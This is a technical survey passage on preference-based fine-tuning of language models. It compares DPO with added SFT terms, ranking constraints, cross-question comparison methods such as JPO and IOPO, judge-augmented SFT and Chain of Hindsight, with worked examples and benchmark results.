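Adding an SFT loss on the preferred answer limits how far that answer's log-probability can fall. Suppose the total loss is L = L_SFT + λ·L_rank, with L_SFT averaged over tokens. On the bleach question, L starts at 1.2 + 0.5λ. L_rank can't be negative, so L_SFT can't exceed L. As long as training doesn't raise L above its starting value, A's mean log-probability therefore can't fall below -(1.2 + 0.5λ). With λ = 1 this floor is -1.7, which rules out the drop to -2.0. With λ = 10 it is -6.2, which is far too low to prevent that drop.

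The supervised loss puts a floor under the probability of the preferred answers only on average over the training data, so the probability of a single answer can fall further, and the floor doesn't cover new questions. The loss also doesn't determine which other answers get the remaining probability. If the preferred answer is mediocre, the loss trains the model to give a mediocre answer.

Liu and colleagues offer a deeper reason to include the term. Their concern is over-optimisation, where a policy earns ever higher scores from an imperfect reward model while its answers get worse, as in the RRHF run that ended in a string of pleasantries. A reward model learned from a finite set of comparisons can be badly wrong about answers unlike any in the data. They therefore look for the policy P that does best against the least favourable plausible reward model r:

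max_P min_r { η·E[r(x, y) - r(x, y₀) - β·KL(P ‖ P_ref)] + L_RM(r) }

Here y comes from the policy and y₀ from a baseline, such as the preferred answers in the dataset. The KL term measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model P_ref, and L_RM is the Bradley-Terry loss on the preference pairs. A reward model that contradicts the data has a higher L_RM. When the data don't determine an answer's quality, minimizing over reward models gives that answer a low reward, so the policy gains nothing by shifting toward it.

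Three steps turn this into something a developer can run. Under certain conditions on the set of reward models, swapping the maximum and the minimum leaves the solution unchanged. For a fixed r, the best policy is then proportional to P_ref·exp(r/β), which means that r equals β·log(P/P_ref) plus a term that depends only on the question. Substituting this for r turns L_RM into DPO's loss, the question-only term cancels, and what remains of the penalty is the log-probability of the baseline answers:

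L = L_DPO + ηβ·L_SFT

The mixing weight ηβ multiplies the supervised loss, which here is summed over tokens. DPO already has a parameter, β, that discourages moving away from the starting model. Liu and colleagues point out that β changes only the size of each pair's gradient, whereas the supervised term changes its direction.

They prove that, with high probability, the learned policy falls short of any comparison policy by at most an amount that shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of preference pairs. The proof assumes that the data cover the answers the comparison policy would give, that the true reward is among the reward models considered, and that training finds the optimum. The rate is more informative than the bound's numerical value, because the bound contains the factor (1 + e^R)², where R is the highest possible reward. With R = 5 and 64,000 pairs, the bound exceeds 50, though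 no policy can fall short by more than 5. They also set η and β so that the weight on L_SFT shrinks roughly as 1/N, which suggests that the supervised term matters most when comparisons are scarce.

### How well the supervised term works in practice

Liu and colleagues report better results than DPO's on two standard chat benchmarks, and a much smaller drop in the probability of preferred answers. In the refusal experiment, an SFT term prevented the fall in refusal rates. Razin and colleagues got higher refusal rates than with the SFT term, though, by leaving the loss unchanged and training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. The answers in these pairs are clearly different, so choosing them removes the cause of the displacement that the supervised term counteracts.

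A more recent test found a small benefit from adding the supervised loss. In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B on L_DPO + λ·L_SFT with five values of λ from 0.01 to 0.5. The best value, 0.03, raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of open-ended instructions, from 24.3% to 26.1%, but left the unadjusted rate at 21.9%. They chose λ by its score on this same benchmark, so the 1.8-point gain may be an overestimate. A weight this small also only loosely limits how far the probability of preferred answers can fall. DPO's loss starts at log 2, about 0.69, and can't go below zero, so its decrease can offset an average fall of up to 0.69/0.03, or 23, in the log-probability of a whole preferred answer.

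Ranking accuracy hardly moved either, from 55.9% to 56.3%. Yuan and colleagues attribute much of DPO's trouble here to a different fault, which comes from measuring progress against the starting model. If the worse answer starts 3 units of log-probability ahead and its lead shrinks to 1, the order is still wrong, but at β = 1 the weight on the pair's gradient has already dropped from 0.5 to 0.12. Their remedy, which treats the starting gap as zero in such pairs, raised the adjusted win rate to 28.8%, the unadjusted rate to 28.5% and ranking accuracy to 60.4%, so a supervised term evidently can't replace a better comparison.

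The supervised loss can also be too weak to have much effect. *Learning to Translate Ambiguous Terminology by Preference Optimization on Post-Edits* (2025) reports that a preference loss requiring a wide gap between two translations easily overwhelmed the supervised loss, especially when the model already fitted the preferred translations well. The paper adds a weight to the supervised loss to restore the balance.

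More recent papers also combine supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with preference training. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) adds an SFT term to DPO to prevent collapse in a model that handles images. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) makes SFT a constraint on the optimisation instead of adding it to the loss. *SLIME* (2026) combines a supervised term on the preferred answer with a penalty for pushing any token of the rejected answer to a very low probability, on the grounds that rejected answers are often fluent and partly correct.

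### Limiting the push on weaker answers

Protecting the weaker answers is an older idea, and the experiments behind it are the clearest warning against relying on the SFT term alone. They appear in *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Alignment* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023), by a different group from RRescue's. The paper first measured the ranking accuracy of four LLaMA models after SFT on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The models scored correct solutions above incorrect ones only about 70% of the time, and those that solved more problems also ranked better. This suggested that training a model to rank solutions might help it solve problems.

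Researchers sampled eight solutions to each of 1,000 problems, had ChatGPT rate the solutions, and fine-tuned LLaMA-7B with several ranking losses. Every run included the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss.

| Loss added to SFT | Problems solved | Ranking accuracy | Problems solved, with constraint | Ranking accuracy, with constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.8% | 68.7% | – | – |
| RRHF | 7.5% | 87.4% | 25.5% | 79.9% |
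| PRO | 18.7% | 86.6% | 25.8% | 80.3% |
| Their own ranking loss | 7.0% | 88.9% | 26.1% | 81.4% |

Without a constraint, the models became much better at ranking solutions but worse at writing them. In one example, the output degenerated into repeated, meaningless fragments. The solutions probably got worse because even an incorrect one from a fine-tuned model is mostly good text, with sensible sentences and several correct steps, and the ranking loss lowers the probability of all of it. Lower probability for correct solutions can't be the whole explanation, because PRO reduced that probability more than RRHF did yet solved far more problems.

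Reducing the weight of RRHF's ranking loss from 1 to 0.1 helped, but the model still solved only 18.8% of problems, fewer than with plain SFT. PRO did better because of its scaling by reward differences. Without that scaling, it solved only 7.2%. The scaling had made little difference in Song and colleagues' dialogue experiments, so a training method that works for dialogue may fail in mathematics.

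The detached constraint, the simpler of the two, blocks the gradient through the weaker answer's score. With it, RRHF would still push A up by two units on the bleach question but would no longer push B or C down. Blocking the gradient only for the lowest-rated solutions wasn't enough, and the model solved 12.6% of problems.

The boundary constraint, which the group used with its own loss, lowers a weaker answer's score only until it is β below that of the lowest-scoring better answer. If the score falls further, the constraint raises it again. (This β is unrelated to DPO's.) For example, if β = 0.15 and the lowest-scoring better answer, A, scores -1.2, the boundary for C is -1.35. Too large a β makes answers worse again, so β has to be tuned for each model and dataset.

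Neither constraint guarantees a correct order, and ranking accuracy is lower with them than without. The detached version also loses most of what distinguishes a ranking loss, because training that only raises the probability of better answers amounts to SFT on several answers with varying weights. As this would suggest, plain SFT on the good sampled solutions did nearly as well as the constrained ranking loss. Averaged over four models, it solved 29.0% of problems, compared with 29.9% for the constrained ranking loss and 24.8% for SFT on the reference solutions. SFT on sampled solutions thus achieved over four-fifths of the gain without any ranking loss.

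### How much of each

In the RRescue experiments, Wang and colleagues multiplied the ranking loss by a mixing weight and got the best accuracy with weights between 0.01 and 0.1. Human answers in their data were shorter and used rarer words than model answers, so they scored lower, and the ranking loss kept pushing the model to reverse the order. To correct for this, the researchers divided each model answer's log-probability by its length to the power 0.85, rather than by the length itself, which lowered the model answers' scores and left fewer pairs in the wrong order.

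RRescue thus gives the ranking loss a small weight, while Yuan and colleagues give the supervised loss a small weight. The losses are on different scales, and RRescue starts from a pretrained model that has not yet learned the task, whereas Yuan and colleagues start from one that has already been through SFT.

Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, studied the role of that earlier stage directly. They fixed the total number of training examples, at sizes between 100 and 20,000, and varied the share used for SFT from all to none. The rest were preference pairs, used for DPO in a second stage. They ran over 1,000 training runs on models of up to 8 billion parameters, covering summarisation, helpfulness, instruction-following and school mathematics.

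Below 1,000 examples, SFT alone did best. With more data, a larger share of preference pairs was usually better. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples with a quarter for SFT matched 20,000 with three-quarters for SFT. Removing SFT entirely made results worse, most of all in mathematics, where using under 10% of the budget for SFT improved results by 15–20%. Raghavendra and colleagues read 50 of the models' answers to see why. The pretrained model often replied with only a word or phrase. DPO alone brought out some step-by-step reasoning but not the required format, while a small amount of SFT produced both the reasoning and the format.

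These are shares of data in two successive stages, so they don't give a value of λ for a joint loss. They are also based on equal costs per example. When the group generated mathematics data with GPT-4o, a preference label cost $0.0011 and a written solution $0.0023, which strengthens the case for spending most of a large budget on comparisons.

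## What is learned by comparing whole question-answer pairs?

Ranking losses and DPO compare answers to the same question. If the better answers in the data tend to be longer or more cautious, a model can lower its loss by making long or cautious answers more probable for every question, without learning how the answer should depend on the question. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem for reward models. If 80% of the preferred answers are longer than the rejected ones they are paired with, a reward model can reach 80% accuracy by counting tokens. Both answers in an ordinary pair are on topic, so ignoring the question raises the model's loss only slightly.

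Comparing the same answer after two different questions isolates how well it fits each question. The score of an answer y to a question x can be written as s(x, y) = g(y) + h(x, y), where g depends only on the answer and h on how well it fits the question. If A is compared with C on the bleach question, a high enough g(A) gives A the higher score whatever h is. But if A after one question is compared with A after another, g(A) appears in both scores and cancels, so the result depends only on h.

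The remedy in *RRM* is to borrow answers from other questions. Each original pair yields up to 14 further comparisons. In eight of them, one of the question's own answers beats a borrowed one, and in the other six, two borrowed answers tie. A reward model that scores answers by their length gets many of the ties wrong. The extra data raised a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, a test of such models, from 80.6% to 84.2%. The borrowed answers train only the reward model, but they also had a large indirect effect on the policy. A DPO policy trained with this reward model had a length-adjusted win rate of 52.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 33.5% for a policy trained with the ordinary reward model.

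### One answer, several questions

A direct effect requires putting the other questions into the policy's own loss. Zhang and colleagues, whose contrast between instructions appeared earlier as one of the added signals, use

L_contrast = -Σ_i log [ P_θ(y_i | x_i) / Σ_k P_θ(y_i | x_k) ]

Here x_i is the instruction together with the problem it applies to, y_i is the corresponding output, and k runs over every question in the batch. The fraction is the share of y_i's probability that comes from its own question.

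Answer A, the chlorine warning, makes no sense after the question "How do I clean a kettle with vinegar?", which mentions only one substance. Suppose A has a mean log-probability of -1.2 after the bleach question and -1.3 after the kettle question. Over 15 tokens the totals are -18 and -19.5, so the bleach question gets a share of 0.82 and the contrastive loss is 0.20. If training raises both means by 0.4, A overtakes B and C on the bleach question and RRHF's ranking loss drops to zero. The contrastive loss stays at 0.20, because A's log-probability has risen by the same amount after the kettle question. If A instead stays at -1.2 after the bleach question and falls to -1.6 after the kettle question, the contrastive loss drops to about 0.002.

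However, the contrast can't separate A from C. "Yes, the two are safe to combine" also fits the bleach question better than the kettle question, so its loss can be as low as the true answer's, and information about correctness has to come from another source.

Hindsight Instruction Relabeling (HIR), the method that contains this loss, rewrites the instruction when the model answers incorrectly. The model answers reasoning problems, and a script checks each final answer. Correct outputs keep the instruction "Generate a correct answer to this problem", while incorrect ones get "Generate a wrong answer to this problem", which makes them good examples of following their new instruction. The model then trains on all the outputs with the supervised loss, plus λ·L_contrast with λ = 1 and a small term that keeps its outputs varied.

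Zhang and colleagues tested HIR with FLAN-T5-large on 12 tasks from BigBench, a collection of difficult language problems, using a fifth of each task's data for testing. Averaging their task results gives accuracies of 67.7% for HIR, 64.1% for SFT on the correct answers, 56.2% for imitating only the model's own correct outputs, and 34.7% for PPO. HIR's lead over SFT comes entirely from two tasks that involve tracking objects as people swap them, where it scored 61.2% and 42.6% against SFT's 17.0% and 13.4%. SFT averaged about three points higher on the other ten tasks, but it trained on the correct answers, while HIR used only feedback on whether the model's own answers were right.

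These results don't show that the contrastive loss helps, because the ablations never remove it. They remove only the variety term, the label smoothing (a softening of the training targets) and the training on partial outputs. Some of those parts matter a great deal. Without label smoothing, for example, accuracy on one logic task fell from 91.7% to 23.3%. Each batch also mixes both problems and instructions, so an output can match its own question simply because it answers the right problem.

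*Contrastive Instruction Tuning* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares supervised training with and without a related contrastive loss. This loss uses the model's internal vector at the last token of the combined instruction, input and answer. Training pulls this vector towards that of the same example with a paraphrased instruction, and pushes it away from those of examples that share the instruction but have a different input and answer. On ten language-understanding datasets with reworded or corrupted instructions, Alpaca trained with the added loss was on average 2.5 points more accurate than Alpaca trained on the same data with the supervised loss alone.

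The gain appears directly in the model's answers, but those answers are mostly short labels, and the result is better evidence that the model tolerates rephrasing than that it obeys different instructions. When Yan and colleagues drew negative examples from unrelated tasks, the contrastive loss fell quickly but robustness hardly improved, because the model's internal vectors for such tasks were already well separated. They also found that weighting the contrastive loss too heavily damaged the model's ability to write, so they scaled that loss to the size of the supervised loss.

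### Which pair is better?

Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, collect judgments of quality across different questions. They show an annotator two questions, each with an answer, and ask which answer serves its own question better. Their Joint Preference Optimization (JPO) trains on the verdicts with

L_JPO = -log σ( β·log [P_θ(x_w, y_w) / P_ref(x_w, y_w)] - β·log [P_θ(x_l, y_l) / P_ref(x_l, y_l)] )

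where (x_w, y_w) is the winning pair, (x_l, y_l) the losing pair, and P_ref the frozen starting model. The probabilities are joint, covering the question's text as well as the answer's. A joint probability factors as P(x, y) = P(x)·P(y | x), so each log-ratio splits into a question part and an answer part:

log [P_θ(x, y) / P_ref(x, y)] = log [P_θ(x) / P_ref(x)] + log [P_θ(y | x) / P_ref(y | x)]

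If x_w and x_l are the same question, the question parts are equal and cancel in the subtraction. Only the answer parts remain, so the loss reduces to DPO's loss on an ordinary preference pair. JPO can therefore train on a mixture of same-question and cross-question comparisons.

When the questions differ, the question parts stay in the loss, so training can reduce the loss without changing how the model answers. Suppose an annotator prefers reply A after the bleach question to the same reply after the kettle question. With β = 0.1, the loss starts at 0.69, as DPO's does. If training lowers A's log-probability after the kettle question by 10, the loss falls to 0.31, and the model has learned not to give that reply there. The loss would fall just as far if the log-probability of the kettle question fell by 10 and the probabilities of the answers given their questions stayed the same. That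 change doesn't help users, because they supply the question. Bansal and colleagues describe the question part as a correction factor, but their ablations vary the training data and never remove this factor.

Every question in their data also comes with one of its own answers, so a mismatch like the one with the kettle is not typical. A more typical comparison would be between the evasive answer B and sound instructions for descaling the kettle. An annotator can say that the kettle owner got better help. Answer ranking can't express this, because it compares B only with A and C, and even the best answer to one question may be worse than a rejected answer to another.

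### How often people can choose, and what it gains

Bansal and colleagues took their questions from Reddit posts to be summarised and from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. They picked one answer to each question at random and paired the question and answer with a different question and its answer. ChatGPT judged each comparison in both orders, and if its preference reversed when the order changed, the comparison counted as a tie. Human annotators judged 2,000 comparisons, including ordinary ones between two answers to the same question.

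When both answers had been preferred to their original alternatives, or both had been rejected, the annotators judged one question-answer pair better in 71% of cases and called the rest ties. In one example where both had been rejected, one answer suggested that a scratching dog might have dry skin, and the other declined to give a chili recipe. The annotator preferred the advice about the dog because it at least answered the question.

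When one answer had won its first comparison and the other had lost, annotators preferred the earlier loser in 19% of cases and called a tie in 28%. They may still have been consistent, because the result of an answer's first comparison depended on which answer it was compared with.

Bansal and colleagues then trained Mistral-7B with SFT, followed by one of several preference losses. They had ChatGPT compare the trained models' answers with the datasets' reference answers on 500 test questions.

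| Method | Preference data | Win rate, summaries | Win rate, dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | None | 43.8% | 57.4% |
| DPO | Same-question pairs | 67.7% | 71.7% |
| KTO | Answers marked good or bad singly | 71.4% | 71.5% |
| JPO | Same-question and cross-question pairs | 72.9% | 75.0% |
| JPO | Half of each, in the same total number as for DPO | 71.9% | – |
| JPO | Cross-question pairs only | 71.7% | – |

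The main JPO run used about twice as many comparisons as DPO, but JPO keeps most of its advantage on summaries when both use the same number. Training only on comparisons between answers to different questions beat training only on comparisons between answers to the same question by four points. Returns diminish early, with less than one point gained between 4,000 and 9,000 comparisons.

These figures are less impressive when compared with those for KTO, which learns from individual answers labelled good or bad, without cross-question comparisons. On summaries, KTO comes within half a point of the size-matched JPO run. Like JPO, KTO does not tie each answer to one rival, which may explain part of JPO's gain over DPO. JPO's 3.5-point lead over KTO on dialogues is better evidence that the cross-question labels help, though ChatGPT both supplied those labels and judged the results.

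JPO beat DPO by 1.8 points on AlpacaEval 2.0, but Bansal and colleagues collected no new labels for this experiment. They paired answers that had won on one UltraFeedback question with answers that had lost on another, and assumed that the winning answers were better. Their annotators had not confirmed that assumption in almost half of such pairs on the other two datasets.

### Two questions that swap the winner

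Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *IOPO*, bring both kinds of comparison together for instructions that contain several constraints, such as a required format and a forbidden topic. Input-output preference optimization (IOPO) starts from two instructions that differ slightly, x₁ and x₂, and an answer to each, y₁ and y₂. It trains the model to favour the two matching combinations over the two mismatched ones:

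L_IOPO = -log σ( r(x₁, y₁) + r(x₂, y₂) - r(x₁, y₂) - r(x₂, y₁) )

with r(x, y) = β·log [P_θ(y | x) / P_ref(y | x)]. Every question and every answer occurs once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so anything that depends on only one of them cancels.

To apply this design to the bleach example, let x₁ be the bleach question and x₂ be "Is it safe to mix vinegar and water?" The right answer to x₂ is C, which was a dangerous falsehood as an answer to x₁. Suppose a model has learned only to favor warnings, so that r is 2 for A and 0 for C after either question. Its loss on an ordinary preference pair for the bleach question is only 0.13. Its IOPO loss is log 2, or 0.69, the same as if it had learned nothing.

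Plain DPO, however, can use the same four combinations as two preference pairs with the winner and loser swapped. If m₁ is the lead of A over C after the bleach question and m₂ is the lead of C over A after the water question, DPO minimises -log σ(m₁) - log σ(m₂), while IOPO's four terms can be rearranged to give -log σ(m₁ + m₂). IOPO is therefore less strict in one respect, because a large lead after one question can make up for the lack of a lead after the other. With m₁ = 4 and m₂ = 0, its loss is only 0.02 although the model has no preference after the water question, whereas DPO would still incur a loss of 0.69 for that question.

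The experiments can separate the effect of the new loss from that of the new data. Zhang, Yu and colleagues trained two models on about 119,000 instructions and tested them on several benchmarks. The table shows strict accuracy on IFEval, whose constraints a program can check, so the score does not depend on a language model's judgment.

| Training | Qwen2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released chat model | 51.6% | 74.3% |
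| SFT | 52.3% | 71.0% |
| DPO | 52.7% | 71.5% |
| Two answers compared after each of two similar instructions | 56.7% | 77.9% |
| One answer compared after the two instructions | 55.1% | 77.3% |
| IOPO | 59.9% | 78.2% |

IOPO beat DPO by 7.2 and 6.7 points. But ordinary answer comparisons on the paired instructions accounted for 4.0 and 6.4 of those points, so most of the gain seems to come from data in which a small change to the instruction reverses the preference. Comparing one answer under two instructions worked almost as well as comparing two answers under one, which suggests that such data provide much the same information whichever comparison the loss uses. On the other benchmarks, IOPO beat DPO by 0.7 to 3.0 points. It also needed twice as much memory as DPO and about 30% more training time.

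*Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) obtains its instructions with less work, in a way similar to HIR. If an answer breaks a constraint, the method reverses that constraint in the instruction so that the answer satisfies every constraint. It also adds a margin to DPO's loss, so the preferred answer must lead the other by more when the two differ on more constraints.

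### Do comparisons across unrelated questions mean anything?

People do compare unlike things, and Bansal and colleagues give the example of a shopper who finds a detailed camera review better than a vague film review. They concede, however, that when two questions call for different virtues, an annotator's choice may reflect only which virtue the annotator values more. For example, "how to cook fried rice?" calls for helpfulness, while a request for help in stealing a neighbour's wifi calls for refusal. Bansal and colleagues suggest considering how similar the questions are when choosing what to compare. *Relative Preference Optimization* (2024) similarly contrasts winning and losing answers from related questions and weights each contrast by how similar the questions are.

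*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) makes a theoretical case for comparing answers to different questions. The Bradley-Terry model does not require the two items to share a question. Annotators make fewer mistakes when the gap in quality is wide, and the paper proves that, under mild conditions on how quality is distributed, randomly chosen answers to different questions differ more in quality on average than two answers to the same question. In its worked example, an annotator who labels 67.5% of pairs correctly would reach 77.8% if the variance in quality were four times as large.

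The proof assumes that all answers lie on one scale of quality and that a given gap in quality is equally easy to see whether or not the questions match. The agreement rates that Bansal and colleagues measured are evidence against the second assumption. For summaries, two people agreed on 69% of same-question comparisons and 62% of cross-question ones. For dialogues, the rates were 70.1% and 68.8%. Agreement isn't the same as accuracy, but if the assumption held, the wider gaps in cross-question pairs should have raised agreement.

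A further difficulty for training a policy is that much of the extra spread comes from the questions, since some are easier to answer well than others. If a pair is preferred because its question is easier, the label may be correct but teach the model nothing about how to answer the harder question.

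## Does asking the model which answer is better improve the answers it writes?

Unlike the losses described so far, a judgment task has the model answer a written question about quality. Practice at this might also improve the model's writing, because training on many different tasks tends to make a model better at following instructions in general. LAION's *Supervised Datasets*, a planning page for the open-source chat assistant Open Assistant, recommended existing datasets for this reason, including some with very short outputs, such as predicting a rating from a review. Choosing between two answers is a similar task, and it is also about answer quality, but a one-letter reply gives the model little practice in writing.

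### How judge-augmented SFT works

Lee and colleagues call their mixture of answers to imitate and comparisons to judge judge-augmented SFT. The reply to each comparison is a stock sentence ending in the letter A or B, so only the letter depends on the answers. With 1 and 2 as labels, to avoid confusion with the bleach answers, the chlorine warning and the falsehood give three training examples:

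| Input | Target |
|---|---|
| The bleach question | The chlorine warning |
| The question, the warning as answer 1, the falsehood as answer 2 | 1 |
| The question, the falsehood as answer 1, the warning as answer 2 | 2 |

The third example is included to counter position bias, a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. When both orders are included, position doesn't predict which answer is better. A model that uses only position can do no better than give each label a probability of 0.5, which results in a loss of 0.69 per example. To get a lower loss, it has to use the text of the answers.

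Lee and colleagues again present each pair in both orders when they use the trained judge, and average the probabilities. Suppose the judge gives the warning a probability of 0.8 when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second. The average of 0.6 favours the warning, although the judge preferred the falsehood in the second order. *MENLO* (2025), which trains judges to grade answers in 47 languages, also includes both orders in its training data. Averaging hides how often a verdict changes with the order, which is why *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) distinguishes ordinary accuracy from a "consistent accuracy" that takes order into account. A judge that always picks the first answer gets 50% ordinary accuracy over both orders, even though its choice changes whenever the order is swapped.

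Two refinements use UltraFeedback's separate GPT-4 ratings for qualities such as truthfulness. In one, the template names a single principle for comparing the answers, so the same two answers can get different labels under different principles. For example, B, which is evasive, beats C, which is false, on truthfulness, but C could win on instruction-following because it answers the question. The other refinement adds a written rationale, taken from GPT-4's explanations of its ratings. The judge gives the letter of its choice before the rationale, so the rationales can improve its verdicts only through their effect on training.

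### The direct effect on written answers

Lee and colleagues do not directly compare plain SFT with judge-augmented SFT, but they report win rates for both in separate tables. These come from AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 questions with those of text-davinci-003.

| Data | Training of Llama-2-7B | Win rate | Judgment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-Helpful, the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF | SFT | 24.75% | – |
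| HH-Helpful | SFT and judgments | 20.26% | 67.84% |
| UltraFeedback | SFT | 68.99% | – |
| UltraFeedback | SFT and overall judgments | 67.4% | 80.5% |
| UltraFeedback | SFT and judgments by principle | 59.3% | 81.6% |
| UltraFeedback | SFT and judgments by principle, with rationales | 65.7% | 84.0% |

Adding the judgment task lowered the win rate in all four versions. As far as the paper describes them, the setups match except that the judge-augmented models take more training steps, because their dataset is larger. Every model starts from the same pretrained Llama-2-7B and trains all its parameters for one epoch with the same batch size and learning rate. On HH-Helpful, both models imitate answers from the same two parts of the dataset.

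With 805 questions, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the 1.6-point drop for overall judgments on UltraFeedback could be due to chance. The 4.5-point drop on HH-Helpful is probably real. The score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions whose answers GPT-4 grades out of 10, also fell, from 4.63 to 4.19. The 9.7-point drop for judgments by principle is far too large to be sampling error, though each figure appears to come from a single training run.

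The judge-augmented model still did worse after preference training. DPO on the HH-Helpful pairs brought the plain SFT model to a win rate of 35.14%, but training the judge-augmented model on the same pairs brought it to only 28.57%. It also scored slightly lower on the paper's two other benchmarks. This comparison, too, uses figures from different tables.

Lee and colleagues suspect that the judgment examples crowd out the examples that teach the model to write answers. The version with principles has 202,887 comparisons and 57,569 answers to imitate. The number of comparisons is odd, so it can't count each one in both orders. If training uses both orders, as the paper describes, there are about seven judgment examples for every answer, and a batch of 128 examples contains about 16 answers. In the version with overall judgments, the ratio is two to one.

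The count can't be the whole explanation, though. HH-Helpful has the lowest ratio, about 1.3 to one, and still lost more than UltraFeedback did with overall judgments. Adding rationales also recovered 6.4 of the lost points without changing the basic task. Lee and colleagues speculate that a target with a rationale resembles an ordinary answer more than a single letter does. Another possible explanation is that GPT-4 wrote the rationales, which gave the model more GPT-4 prose to imitate before GPT-4 judged its answers. The paper doesn't include an experiment that varies the number of judgments while keeping their form the same, which would help separate these explanations.

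The choice of answers to imitate mattered more than the judgment task. One judge-augmented model was trained to imitate only the preferred replies in the base part of HH-Helpful and had a win rate of 5.78%. Adding replies from the online part, which come from a model that had already undergone preference training, raised the win rate by 14.5 points.

### Larger models and more general judges

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, made the comparison that Lee and colleagues left out by fine-tuning Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written Open Assistant answers, with and without 1,630 evaluation examples. Each evaluation example presents a single answer, and the model learns to write a short justification followed by a score from 0 to 5. To make these examples, Yuan and colleagues had the model trained on the answers alone write evaluations, and kept those whose scores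 agreed with a human ranking of the answers, so no stronger model contributed any text.

| Measure | SFT | SFT and evaluation data |
|---|---|---|
| Wins when GPT-4 compared the two models on 256 prompts | 30.9% | 30.5% |
| MT-Bench | 6.85 | 6.78 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 50.72% | 60.27% |
| Answer pairs scored in the same order as people ranked them | 65.1% | 78.7% |

Judging improved by 13.6 points, and open-ended writing did not change. Yuan and colleagues call this a positive result because the model learned to judge without writing any worse. They also mapped the examples by similarity and found that the evaluation data was separate from ordinary instructions, which may be why neither affected the other. Training on judgments did more harm to writing in Lee and colleagues' experiments. The difference could come from Yuan and colleagues' much larger model, smaller share of judgment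 data (about one example for every two answers) or longer targets.

The mathematics score is odd. Llama 2 got 56.80% on GSM8K before any fine-tuning, so plain SFT lowered its score by six points, and adding the evaluation data raised it by more than that. Training the model to write a justification before a score may have preserved some of its step-by-step reasoning. But its score on MT-Bench's mathematics questions barely changed, from 3.00 to 3.05, and its score on the reasoning questions fell. Yuan and colleagues describe the benchmark results as roughly unchanged and don't discuss the GSM8K jump, which should be replicated before anyone builds on it.

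Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim in *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability*. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on 20,000 SFT examples and 20,000 preference pairs, with about four judgment examples for each example of general data. GPT-4o wrote the judgments as step-by-step analyses, and the SFT stage used only those in which it picked the right answer whichever answer came first. The trained model scored 8.89 on the first turn of MT-Bench and 7.31 on AlignBench, a test of Chinese chat. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the developer's chat version of the same base model, scored 8.82 and 7.41. Across seven benchmarks, the trained model averaged 83.4 and the Instruct model 83.1.

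Yu and colleagues conclude that training on judgments improves general ability. Their comparison can't establish that, because they trained no model on the general fifth of the data alone and give no scores for the base model. A good base model might need only a few thousand general examples to reach the same level. The result does show that a dataset made up mostly of judgments can produce a competent chat model, at least when the judgments are long and well reasoned. This is a noticeably better result than the 59.3% that Lee and colleagues got with one-letter targets.

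*CompassJudger-2* (2025) left out one kind of training data at a time. Rejection-sampled data, made by generating several outputs and keeping those that pass a check, was essential for judging and also raised scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and ArenaHard, a benchmark of demanding user requests. This is evidence for a direct benefit, although the training loss also contained a reward-based term. *Primal Generation, Dual Judgment* (2026) is evidence against such a benefit from plain SFT. It trained a model to rank candidate solutions, once by SFT on a stronger model's rankings and once by reinforcement learning on the same data. SFT improved the rankings from 70.1 to 73.6 on a 100-point scale. But the paper attributes the improvement in the model's own solutions, from 65.4% to 68.5% correct at the first attempt, to reinforcement learning and not to any natural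 overlap between ranking solutions and writing them.

### Better and worse answers in one text

A judgment task gives the model two answers and trains it to produce the verdict. Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel (2023), in *Chain of Hindsight Aligns Language Models with Feedback*, do the reverse, supplying the verdict and training the model to produce the answers. A training text on the bleach question might read:

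"Is it safe to mix bleach and vinegar? Bad: Yes, the two are safe to combine. Good: No. The two react and release chlorine gas, which is poisonous."

The loss covers the answers but not the feedback words "Bad" and "Good". When the model writes the better answer, "No", it has the worse one in its context and can learn how they differ. Other templates use fuller phrases or put the good answer first. After training, the prompt contains the user's question and the word "Good" but no bad answer, so the method adds almost no computation when the model is used. The approach resembles Hindsight Instruction Relabeling, except that each training text in that method contained only one output.

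Two answers to the same question often share most of their words, so the model could lower its loss by copying the first into the second. To discourage this, the method hides a random 0 to 5% of the earlier tokens during training.

Liu and colleagues trained GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and OPT models on human preference data, then hired 75 people to compare the outputs. The table shows the share of comparisons that Chain of Hindsight won and lost; the rest were ties.

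| Compared with | Summaries, won and lost | Dialogues, won and lost |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the good answers | 44.0%, 28.2% | 39.4%, 19.1% |
| SFT on good and bad answers, each with its label | 42.3%, 29.6% | 36.8%, 22.1% |
| SFT with a penalty on the bad answers | 61.7%, 21.4% | 56.0%, 13.9% |
| RLHF with PPO | 45.3%, 30.8% | 36.9%, 23.4% |

The second row is the most informative comparison because labelled SFT also trains on good and bad answers, but one at a time. The lead over it, 12.7 points on summaries and 14.7 on dialogues, should therefore come mostly from putting both answers in one text. Richer wording contributed little. When raters compared versions with and without the fuller phrases, they called a tie in 74.3% of cases, preferred the fuller version in 15.1%, and preferred the other in 10.6%. The poor result for the penalty fits the earlier finding that making bad answers less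 likely can damage good ones.

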